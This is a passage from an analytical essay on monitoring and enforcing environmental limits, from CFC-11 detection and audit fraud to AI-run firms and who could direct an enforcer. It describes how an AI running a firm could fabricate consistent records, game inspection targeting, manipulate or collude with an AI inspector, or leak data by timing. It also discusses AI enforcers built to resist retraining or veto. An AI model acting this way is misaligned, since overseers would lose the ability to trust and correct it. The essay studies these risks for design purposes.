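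It is harder to say whether the production stopped completely. Emissions returned to their 2008–2012 level, but the banks should have been leaking less by 2019, so some production may have continued. Depending on how fast that leakage should have fallen, emissions in 2019 were 1 to 50 Gg above what lawful sources would explain. The same uncertainty affects estimates of the violation itself. Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, put the unexpected emissions of 2014–2016 at 23.2 Gg a year, well above the original estimate of 13, partly because they inferred a shorter lifetime for the gas.

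The delay did little harm in this case. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions will set back the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide. If high emissions had continued, the setback could have been about 7 years at middle latitudes and 20 at the poles. The illegal emissions stayed roughly level from 2014 to 2018, whereas an activity that doubled every year would have grown 32-fold in the five years between the start of the rise and the first paper.

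Faster analysis would have removed only part of the delay. Changing winds distort a single year's global estimate, and the distortion shrinks only over three to five years. At Gosan, though, the plumes had been getting stronger since 2013. An AI system that repeated the wind calculation every month might have raised a regional alarm years earlier. More stations near industrial areas would help at least as much as faster analysis.

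CFC-11 was also unusually easy to police. Air trapped in polar snow before industry made CFC-11 contains no detectable amount of it, which shows that the gas has no important natural source. Reported production was close to zero, so any sustained rise was suspicious. By contrast, people emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to *Harnessing natural and mechanical airflows for surface-based atmospheric pollutant removal* (2025). An extra 13,000 tonnes, the same mass as the rise in CFC-11, would be one part in three million.

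### What AI adds today

AI is most useful where there are too many images for people to look through, such as images of the sea. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but crews can switch the transmitter off, and many fishing boats aren't required to carry one.

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, to look for vessels missing from public tracking. A detection program picked out bright objects on the water in images from 2017 to 2021. Neural networks then estimated each vessel's length and classified it as fishing or non-fishing. The researchers compared these vessels with AIS broadcasts from the same time and place. They found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to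 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels did not appear in public tracking.

The system detected about 95 per cent of vessels longer than 50 metres and about 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but did much worse with smaller ones. It covered mainly coastal waters, where most industrial activity takes place, and left out most of the open ocean.

Two 2025 studies of marine protected areas show that an untracked vessel isn't necessarily an illegal one. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin et al.) found industrial fishing vessels in 47 per cent of the coastal protected areas it studied, and about two-thirds of those vessels were untracked. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor et al.) found only one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres of these more strictly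 protected areas at the time a satellite passed, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters.

These results are compatible because the studies looked at different places. Raynor and colleagues considered only areas that ban industrial fishing, while many of the protected areas in the other study allow it. Satellites could count boats in both sets of areas, but identifying which ones were breaking a rule also required a map of the fishing rules.

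On land, Dynamic World, which Google and the World Resources Institute launched in 2022, uses a neural network to label every 10-metre square in new satellite images as crops, trees, water, buildings or one of five other types of cover. This could help detect landowners replacing farmland with infrastructure for machines, as they do in one version of the production web. In tests, however, the labels matched the experts' consensus only 73.8 per cent of the time. Comparing images over several months removes some mistakes, such as those due to thin cloud, but not those the network repeats in every image.

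Even a much better system would produce far more false alarms than correct detections, because violators are rare. Suppose an AI system checks a million factories, of which 100 exceed a limit. It catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The enforcer's list then contains 95 violators and about 10,000 factories that comply. The enforcer could sensibly use this list to decide where to look more closely, but shutting down every plant on it would be a disaster.

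### Detecting a deliberate change to the planet

The producers of CFC-11 changed the atmosphere as a side effect. Somebody could also change it deliberately through stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spreading reflective particles about 20 kilometres up to cool the Earth. An unauthorised programme would be dangerous to run. Stopping it would also be dangerous, because within one to three years the Earth would warm by as much as the programme had been cooling it.

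In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) consider how states could monitor such a programme, though they regard actual use as premature. The first problem they raise is measuring the effect. Satellites can measure the Earth's energy imbalance, but greenhouse gases, volcanoes and clouds also affect it. The Earth absorbs an average of about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so a programme strong enough to offset 1 watt per square metre would change that by only 0.4 per cent.

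Yahav and colleagues therefore propose measuring the layer of particles itself: its mass, height, spread across latitudes and particle sizes. Anyone with the right instruments could then calculate the cooling without relying on the operator. The measurements would require satellites, aircraft or balloons that can collect samples in the stratosphere, and qualified laboratories. The results would go into a public database so that each state could check the others' figures.

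Finding out who is responsible is harder, because winds mix particles from different sources within weeks. The proposal is to mark the particles in the factory. Each batch would carry a public code made of harmless trace elements or isotopes. A second, hidden signature, known only to the coordinating authority and accredited laboratories, would show which factory made the batch. Someone who copied the public code would still get the hidden signature wrong.

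Marking particles would work well among states that had agreed to it, for example to catch a member that injected more than its share. It would do much less against an outsider. Yahav and colleagues say that unmarked particles would be just as identifiable, but the lack of a mark would only show that a particle did not come from an authorised factory, not which other factory made it. The marks also require purpose-built solid particles, and an outsider could use sulphur, which volcanoes also put into the stratosphere. Three of the paper's four authors work for Stardust Labs, which develops engineered particles, so they have an interest in a system that depends on such particles.

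An enforcer would probably do better to look for the aircraft. Sustained cooling requires repeated injections for decades, and the flights, airfields and supply of material would be difficult to hide for that long. A few test flights might well escape notice, but they would have very little effect on the climate.

### What outside sensing misses

Global measurements are too uncertain to reveal small sources. In the CFC-11 case, the limited number of sampling sites alone made each year's emission estimate uncertain by 1.5 to 3 Gg. A plant that released 1 Gg a year would not have stood out, nor would a new one in a region with no station nearby. Missing a small source is tolerable for a gas that does harm in proportion to its mass, but not for an engineered organism that can multiply.

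Outside sensors measure only what escapes from a building, which may be a small part of what is produced or used inside. The illegal CFC-11 most likely went into insulating foam. Only 25 to 45 per cent of it escapes while companies make the gas and install the foam, and the rest stays sealed in the foam for years. Production may therefore have been two to four times the detected emissions, and much of the damage is still to come.

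Satellites can detect groundwater loss from tiny changes in gravity, but only over areas hundreds of kilometres across. So they can show that a region's aquifer is emptying, but not whose pumps are responsible.

Heat is harder to hide, because a factory has to release it into the air, water or ground even if its machines are buried deep. A large plant could make its heat less obvious by spreading it through a river or the sea, but it could not store the heat for long without overheating its equipment.

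Substances that nobody measures are a bigger gap. ETH Board's *Emissions of banned ozone-destroying chemicals increasing* describes five lesser-known CFCs, with few or no known uses, whose emissions rose after the 2010 phase-out. Together, these emissions do about a tenth as much harm to the ozone layer as current emissions of CFC-11. Researchers found the increase because 14 stations around the world were already measuring these gases, but no such network exists for most registered chemicals.

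An enforcer could reduce this gap by storing air and water samples from many places every week. Researchers have used old air in polar snow to reconstruct CFC-11 levels back to the 1930s, decades before anyone began measuring them. Once somebody recognised a new hazard, an enforcer could similarly check the stored samples to see when and roughly where it first appeared, though this would not prevent the harm done before the hazard was recognised.

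Even the most accurate sensors cannot find a violator when the harmful emissions are legal. The Montreal Protocol restricts the production and consumption of CFCs but does not prohibit leaks from old refrigerators and foam. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues estimate that if nobody recovers the gases these still contain, the leaks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. Illegal production of CFC-11 will delay it by six months to three years.

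## Verifying compliance when the operator controls the evidence

Air samples and satellite images can lead an enforcer to a province or a stretch of coast, but closing a particular plant takes evidence from the site itself, where the operator reads the meters, keeps the books and often knows when inspectors are coming. Economists have measured how people use that control, usually by comparing the official readings with another measurement that nobody on site could alter.

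### Cheating on air monitors

China judges its city leaders partly on environmental targets, and for years the cities ran their own air monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared each city's readings before and after its monitors began reporting automatically. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, jumped by 35 per cent and stayed up. Pollution itself would not have risen that much just because the equipment changed, so the old figures had probably left out about a quarter of it. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the false figures had kept some people from protecting themselves.

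Automation made cheating harder but did not end it. Officials sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the central government responded by handing the stations to six private companies. It split most provinces between companies and paid the operating costs itself so that no city would pay its own monitor.

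Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found strong signs that cities still paid the companies running their stations, by buying other things from them. The six companies were also major suppliers of monitoring equipment. After the reform, the chance that a city had given a contract to the company running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After such a contract, the stations reported cleaner air but satellite readings did not change, and officials took fewer air-pollution cases against plants within 15 kilometres of a station. The extra contracts appeared only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. By a rough estimate, collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed these contracts. Satellites measure air pollution less precisely than ground stations do, but the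 link with promotions makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

In the United States, local areas looked cleaner than they were without falsifying any data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to show that pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days than on the days in between. There was no gap at sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed.

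The average gap of 1.6 per cent is small, about the difference between a weekday and a weekend, but it was over 7 per cent in counties that had recently come close to the legal limit and almost zero in the same counties after a spell of good air. Local governments seem to have contributed, since they were 10 per cent more likely to issue public warnings on monitored days asking people to pollute less. The EPA accepted this to save about 12 million dollars a year. An enforcer could remove most of the problem by measuring all the time or keeping the schedule secret.

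Some local governments may go further and switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for shutdowns that coincided with the local government's own pollution alerts, and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors. The natural remedy is to count a missing reading as a bad one. Each site would then need a spare instrument, so that an honest operator isn't penalized when one breaks.

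### Paying auditors to be accurate

Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a certified private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some audits sold for 200 to 300 dollars, less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors presumably never took them.

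In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They put a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. Each of these plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements. An independent agency visited unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well its readings matched the repeats.

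Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just under it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut false passes by 80 per cent. The same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from giving the work to better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

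The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Repeat measurements look especially useful for an enforcer because repeating a small share of readings is likely to include some of the invented ones. If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents ten has only an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them is checked. A single mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions vary from week to week, but if an auditor's readings are always lower than the repeats, the enforcer has reason to investigate.

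Chinese cities also had monitors that somebody else had assigned and paid for, and their readings were still inaccurate. The difference may be that the Chinese monitoring companies had other things to sell. A ban on side contracts would help, though Fisman and colleagues suggest it might have discouraged companies from bidding for the monitoring work. Replacing the human auditor with an AI system would not remove this conflict of interest, because the company that supplies the system may well want to sell other software to the firms under audit.

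### Choosing whom to inspect

Under the Clean Water Act, American regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities and inspect fewer than a tenth of them in a given year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) used data from past inspections to predict which facilities would fail the next one. They calculated that sending inspectors to the riskiest sites could uncover over seven times as many violations. When they gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept to each state's inspection budget, the number of violations inspectors would find only doubled.

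Those were calculations, and there was good reason to doubt that they would hold up in the field, because a model of this kind learns from places that inspectors chose to visit, which may differ from the places they ignored. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* faced this problem with hazardous waste, where its data covered only about 2 per cent of sites. The paper predicted that its model would raise the share of inspections that find a severe violation by 46 per cent. In a national trial with the EPA, some inspections went to the model's choices and others to the staff's, and the share rose by 79 per cent. A project page, E&E Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, puts the gain at 82 per cent and reports that the EPA decided to use the approach nationwide.

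England's Environment Agency also plans to use machine learning to spot odd figures in the returns that waste companies file, and to replace fixed inspection schedules with visits based on risk, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026). The agency estimates that only 27 per cent of waste crimes are reported to it. In the United States, J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial under the Clean Air Act to test whether inspectors follow machine-learning predictions. Inspectors would get access to the predictions in stages.

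Choosing sites well matters because some fault is easy to find. Between 2020 and 2024, American inspectors visited 5,499 of 6,827 large producers of hazardous waste and found violations at 4,661 (85 per cent) of the sites they visited, according to E&E News' *Watchdog*. An enforcer that acted on every violation would have to pursue almost the whole industry, so it has to pick out the few violations that threaten a habitability limit.

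A firm run by AI could exploit this kind of targeting. It could submit slightly different returns from a thousand subsidiaries, see which ones led to inspections, and write the rest to avoid inspection. England's plan also includes fewer routine visits to sites with consistently good records, so a patient operator could comply until visits became less frequent and then break the rules. The best protection is the minimum chance of inspection that Hino and colleagues built into their more cautious version. This takes visits away from sites where they would have found more violations, but no firm can reduce its chance of a visit to zero.

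### Counting what goes in and out

A dishonest operator can hide a process more easily than it can hide the materials that the process consumes. Nuclear inspectors rely on this when they check that nobody has taken plutonium or enriched uranium from a civilian plant. They treat the plant as a box, add up what went in, and subtract what came out and what is still there. The amount missing is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula:

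MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock inspectors find at the end. The part in brackets is the stock that should be there according to the books.

The same calculation works for any substance a director wants to control. Suppose a chemical works starts the year with 600 tonnes of a toxic solvent, receives 10,000 tonnes, ships out 9,950 and has 550 left. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then (600 + 10,000 − 9,950) − 550 = 100 tonnes. Somebody may have poured those 100 tonnes into a river, but if the plant can measure the 10,000 tonnes only to within 1 per cent, the whole difference may be a measurement error. An error in the other direction could hide a real loss of 100 tonnes.

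The problem gets worse as the plant grows. Suppose the 1 per cent is a standard error, so that the result is uncertain by 100 tonnes, and the inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20. They then have to set the alarm at about 164 tonnes. The table shows how often it would detect a diversion of 100 tonnes, and how accurate the measurements would have to be to detect it 95 per cent of the time.

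| Yearly throughput (tonnes) | Uncertainty at 1% error (tonnes) | Chance of catching a 100-tonne diversion | Error allowed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 25 | 99% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 64% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 13% | 0.15% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 8% | 0.08% |
| 80,000 | 800 | 6% | 0.04% |

At 80,000 tonnes the alarm is nearly worthless, because an honest operator sets it off almost as often as a dishonest one. The amount that does harm stays the same as the factory grows, because the river doesn't grow with it, so each doubling of throughput requires scales that are twice as accurate. An economy that doubled every year would need scales a thousand times more accurate within ten years. Growing the industry by adding plants of the same size doesn't help either, because a hundred plants could each lose one tonne without an inspector noticing any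 of the losses.

Nuclear inspectors already face this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with a 1 per cent measurement error could be missing ten bombs' worth without anyone being sure. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*.

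Balancing the material accounts more often helps, up to a point. If the solvent plant did so every month, a sudden loss of 100 tonnes would stand out at once, because the uncertainty for one month is only about 8 tonnes. A slow leak of 8 tonnes a month would be harder to detect in any single month. Over a year, though, random errors partly cancel out, which reduces the total uncertainty from 100 tonnes to about 29. Repeated readings don't correct a scale that always reads 1 per cent low, so inspectors have to bring their own instruments and recalibrate the plant's.

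Inspectors also have to do some of the measuring. An operator that controls the scales can make the books balance, and it is suspicious if material unaccounted for (MUF) comes out at exactly zero every month in a plant full of liquids and powders. According to an interview in training material from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, IAEA inspectors cannot measure every sample, so they verify the operator's measurements and take some of the samples themselves. The repeat visits in Gujarat used much the same method.

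### What changes when AI runs the firm

Auditors catch human fraudsters partly because false records are hard to keep consistent. Delivery notes have to match invoices, invoices have to match bank statements, and a foreman's emails can't mention a tank that was left out of the official records. An AI system that runs the whole firm could quickly produce ten years of consistent paperwork and rewrite it whenever the story had to change, so consistent records would be almost no evidence of compliance.

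An enforcer could at least stop the firm from secretly changing old readings. Each meter could sign its readings with a secret key and immediately send the enforcer a short code computed from them. The code doesn't reveal the readings, but if anyone altered them later, they would no longer match it. This doesn't help if the readings are false to begin with, for example because someone put gauze in the meter's intake.

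A firm's customers and suppliers normally have no reason to help it lie, so their records are a good check. In a production web they might have a reason, since several of the companies could be running copies of the same AI system.

Speed is another difficulty. An inspector who takes a month to understand a production line learns nothing useful if the firm rebuilds the line every week. The director could require firms to announce changes and wait for approval, but this would slow down honest firms too. It seems better to let firms change their processes freely and measure what enters and leaves the plant, which inspectors can do without understanding the machines inside. A chemical reaction can turn one compound into another, but it doesn't create or destroy chlorine, so the chlorine that enters a plant must either leave it or still be there. Energy is also conserved, and nearly all of it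 ends up as heat.

The fence method fails where a tiny amount is dangerous, above all with engineered organisms. It also doesn't show which compound the chlorine ended up in. For those hazards, somebody has to go in and understand the process. The reasonable rule is that the process stays off until the operator has explained it well enough for an inspector to test the explanation.

Inspectors could check an AI manager's decisions by rerunning them, which they can't do with a human manager's. An inspector with a copy of the firm's AI system and its recorded inputs could run it again and see whether it gives the orders that appear in the log. If it gives different orders, the log, the inputs or the copy is false.

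### What carries over from plans to verify AI agreements

Two reports work out how rival states could check that neither is secretly building or using forbidden AI. Both concern computer chips rather than pollution, but the problem is similar because a well-funded operator fully controls the site and has strong reasons to hide what happens there.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check both that an operator's declared activities follow the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. An enforcer would have the same two jobs, because accurate meters at one factory can't reveal another that the owner never mentioned. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The table pairs each layer with a possible counterpart at an industrial plant.

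| Layer for AI chips | Counterpart at a plant | Likely weakness at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Pumps and furnaces with built-in meters that sign their readings | The maker of the meter may be dishonest |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Flow meters that inspectors fit to pipes | The operator may lay another pipe |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Heat and power sensors at the fence | Somebody must know what honest production would use |
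| Whistleblowers | Staff, contractors, neighbours | An automated plant may have no staff |
| Interviews | Questioning managers, human or AI | The managers may lie well |
| National intelligence | The same | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several layers of verification help only if they fail independently. If three independent layers each catch a violation half the time, a violator escapes all three one time in eight. But if one company maintains all three, a violator who buys that company escapes every time.

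Automation also weakens the layers that would be easiest to set up. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, while the chip-based layers still need years of work. But a fully automated firm has no employees to report violations. As a partial replacement, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI systems that refuse to help violate an agreement. It rates this as probably feasible for the AI systems of its time, given a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

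The same report describes "compute accounting", which applies material accounting to chips. A data centre keeps a register of its work, and a verifier reruns part of that work at a site both sides trust. If the register is accurate, the operator can show that too few chip-hours are left for anything forbidden. A factory could do the same with electricity by showing that its declared production leaves little of its supply for a hidden process. Here too, a small percentage of a very large supply may be enough to do harm.

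Some proposals would enclose a chip so that it destroys itself if someone tampers with it. Self-destruction would be unacceptable for a blast furnace, but a meter could erase its secret key if someone opened the casing. Its readings would then lack a valid signature, and inspectors would know to investigate.

Both reports acknowledge that little of this exists. Baker and colleagues expect it to remain possible to circumvent the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they warn that verification could itself leak secrets and concentrate power. *Mechanisms* finds that the vast majority of its approaches need years of research and development first. Where the technology is missing, it proposes giving inspectors more access instead, so they can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. These inspections could start immediately if governments agreed to them.

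Industrial pollution would be harder to verify than AI development in at least one respect. Advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain, so inspectors can track them from the factory. Baker and colleagues also consider only operations that use thousands of chips for months. Pumps, land, water and sunlight are too widely available to track this way. A director could look for scarce inputs, such as the carbon tetrachloride used to make CFC-11, but many harmful activities don't require any.

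### Inspecting without learning secrets

Every method that relies on more access faces the objection that inspections can expose secrets. An inspector who sees everything in a chemical plant also sees its recipes, suppliers and costs, all of which are valuable to rivals. States have a stronger objection, because a factory may make missile parts and its power use alone could reveal how many. A government will refuse inspections if it expects them to be used for espionage.

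One proposed solution is an AI inspector that examines everything and reports only "compliant" or "not compliant". Privacy researchers call the general idea structured transparency, meaning that people learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. British and Norwegian laboratories have already built a similar device for arms control, a prototype detector that measures the radiation from an object declared to be a warhead and shows inspectors only a green or red light.

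For a factory, it might work like this:

1. The director and the operator agree on the limit, the question and the inspector's software.
2. They load the software onto sealed hardware that both have examined, with no connection to the outside.
3. The operator supplies its records, and sealed meters supply signed readings.
4. The inspector compares the two, works out the material balance and chooses some readings for people to repeat.
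5. It reports its answer, and the hardware erases everything else.

A series of one-word answers can reveal a lot, even though each one reveals little. Suppose the director asks whether a plant uses less than 500 megawatts, then whether it uses less than 250, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on the number of questions as well as their wording.

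The inspector probably also needs to be able to answer "unable to verify", as well as "compliant" or "not compliant", because an operator could withhold so many records that neither of those would be an honest answer. "Unable to verify" should have consequences nearly as serious as those of a failure. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear inspections, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of guilt.

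If everything is erased, an operator that is told only "not compliant" can't defend itself, and the director can't show anyone else that the finding is sound. It would be fairer to keep the evidence encrypted, split the key between the two sides, and decrypt only the part in dispute. The operator would then have to accept giving up some secrecy in any dispute, even one it wins.

The operator has to trust that the inspector forgets what it saw and cannot secretly pass on information, for example by taking a fraction of a second longer to answer. The operator must also trust that the director has not arranged for the inspector to fail rivals and pass friends. Reading the program would not settle this, because nobody can yet tell how a large AI model will behave in every case by examining its internals.

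The director has to trust that the operator has not fooled the inspector. A firm's AI system could write records meant to manipulate the AI that reads them, and it could practise on a copy of the inspector if it got hold of one. The risk is greater if both systems are versions of the same model, since they may share blind spots and might even cooperate. *Mechanisms* seems right to say that a mutually trusted AI system would be very useful for verification but depends on "favorable developments in AI technology".

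Both sides also have to trust whoever makes the chips the AI inspector runs on and the meters that feed it data. To test the system, human inspectors could plant known violations among the real records, much like the repeat visits in Gujarat, and count how many the AI finds. Each side could also build its own AI inspector and run both on the same evidence inside the sealed hardware. If the two agree, both sides accept the result. If they disagree, people from both sides enter the plant with their own instruments, and the operator loses some of the secrecy the arrangement was meant to protect.

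## Who directs the enforcer, and whether they would act in time

Once inspectors have proved that a plant is breaking a limit, somebody has to order it to stop. The order may eliminate jobs, reduce tax revenue and anger a powerful neighbour, so a lot depends on who gives it and what they stand to lose. The four main candidates for director are a leading state, a coalition of major powers, a treaty body with many members, and an AI system with a standing mandate, meaning a fixed task it carries out without asking permission each time.

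| Director | Who authorises action | Who can veto or revoke it | What happens when a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading state | Its head of government | Its courts, its legislature, the next government | It has no members, but allies can close monitoring stations on their soil |
| Coalition of major powers | The members jointly | Usually any one of them | The coalition loses that member's territory, sensors and money |
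| Treaty body | A vote of the members, or a council they appoint | A large enough minority | The treaty stops binding that country after a notice period |
| AI with a standing mandate | Its founders, once | Nobody, unless the founders provided for it | The AI carries on |

### One leading state

A single government would be the quickest human director. Its president or prime minister could order a plant to close the day the evidence came in. Judges could overrule a bad order, and voters could remove the person who gave it.

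The order would have no legal force abroad, though. A government that wanted to close a foreign factory would have to persuade, threaten or attack the country that hosts it, and that country might well suspect that the environment was an excuse to weaken a competitor. The leading state would also need other countries' help to detect violations. The stations that traced CFC-11 to eastern China are in South Korea and Japan, and either country could have refused to share the readings.

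Governments also reverse their policies. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. An enforcer directed by the US government might have had to change course three times in just over five years. A company that expected a friendlier president could use lawsuits to delay enforcement until the next election.

### A coalition of major powers

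The United Nations Security Council is the closest thing today to this kind of director. It can order sanctions or authorise force. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger put a draft resolution on climate change to the UN Security Council. It set no limit on anyone's emissions and mainly asked the UN to take climate risks into account in its work to prevent conflict. Twelve members voted for it, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Because Russia has a veto, the draft failed.

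India and Russia argued that climate change belonged in the UN's climate talks, where every country has a seat. Their argument about procedure is respectable, but those talks proceed by consensus, so even more countries could block a decision there. A production web that was draining rivers would presumably frighten the Council more than climate change did in 2021, but one permanent member that profited from the factories could still veto action supported by the other fourteen members.

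A coalition could give each member a veto over continuing a dangerous activity, whereas a veto in the Security Council can block action to stop one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions a proposal of this kind, in which the members of an AI treaty hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and each can halt development by withholding its key.

For an economy of automated factories, the equivalent would be operating licences that expire every few months unless the members renew them. A deadlock would then stop the factories, whereas today it stops the regulator from acting. But any member could blackmail the others by threatening to block renewal and shut down their industry. Requiring only three of five members to agree would make blackmail harder, but the factories would then keep running even if two members objected.

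When a member leaves, the coalition loses access to its territory, including any monitoring stations there, and violators may move in. If the departing member also holds a key that the others need, it can leave them unable to act. The coalition would have to decide in advance who inherits a departing member's key. It would also need satellites and spare stations that it could run without that member.

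### A treaty body

A treaty body can include the countries that the major powers would otherwise have to coerce, and it doesn't have to give each of them a veto. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can require deeper cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, as long as it includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting. The new cuts bind every member, including those that voted against them. An enforcer would need a similar power, because limits will change as scientists learn more.

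The International Court of Justice supplied part of the legal basis in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, that this includes regulating private companies, and that a state which fails to do so may owe other countries compensation. The duty comes partly from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a climate treaty, so a country that leaves a treaty still has some obligations.

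The opinion does not bind anyone by itself, and the Court has no police force to enforce it. The UN General Assembly asked for the opinion in March 2023 and waited more than two years for it. An activity that doubled every six months would have grown at least 16-fold in that time.

In 2024 Rockström, the legal scholar Louis Kotzé and colleagues went further. They proposed extending the global commons, traditionally places outside national borders such as the high seas, to "planetary commons" that all states would share a duty to look after. These would include systems that help regulate the whole Earth even if they lie inside a country, such as the Amazon rainforest. The proposal suits the enforcer's task well, because a factory that damages such a system harms people far beyond the country that licensed it. But the countries that own the land would have to consent, and Brazil would want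 a large say over any body that could close farms in the Amazon.

Most treaties let a member leave. Finke examines arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none sets particular conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their termination rules mainly deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has done its job. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons (NPT), for example, requires a departing state to name the extraordinary events that made it leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. It still has nuclear weapons, although according to Finke the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate.

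A treaty can also leave out the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member can then leave only if all the parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke warns that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and some states may never sign it.

Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI require four months' notice of withdrawal, because a country outside the treaty might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete, and members would need to be free to respond before it could build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months. The recommended notice period is fairly short, since roughly 70 per cent of a sample of 86 agreements require more.

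A member that leaves a habitability treaty is the likely source of harm. The other members need time to prepare, so they would want a long notice period, with the sensors running and the limits in force until it ends. In four months, a harmful activity that doubles every year grows by 26 per cent, while one that doubles every month grows 16-fold. If the activity grows fast enough, the enforcer has to be able to act on the day a member gives notice.

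### An AI with a standing mandate

All these directors can hesitate. In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered an "AI Nanny" that would not hesitate. It would be somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over many robots. Its job would be to prevent dangerous technologies while people worked out how to build something better, and it would have to hand over power within 200 years.

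Goertzel's Nanny would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly raising its intelligence. It would avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it had misunderstood its goals. But no government could veto its actions, and the protection for majority opinion would depend on how well the Nanny predicted what people would oppose.

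In 2018, the philosopher Phil Torres argued for a more drastic conclusion. New technologies let small groups do enormous damage, Torres wrote, and more state surveillance would not help enough because the same technologies weaken states. Torres concluded that the only plausible way out is a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, with a friendly superintelligence in charge. Industrial damage is slower than a deliberate attack and easier to see from outside, so the case for such a step is weaker there.

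A third version would begin as a treaty. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), American and Chinese superintelligences design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce an agreement between the two countries. That purpose takes precedence over any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Neither government can leave the agreement, so neither has to trust the other to keep its word. Both still have to trust the superintelligences that designed Consensus-1, because if one of them hid something harmful in it, nobody could retrain Consensus-1 to remove it.

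*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand over control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and the AI could be much better in all these respects. For an enforcer in particular, the main attraction is that its founders have to find the political will only once, while the harmful industries are still small and have few allies in government.

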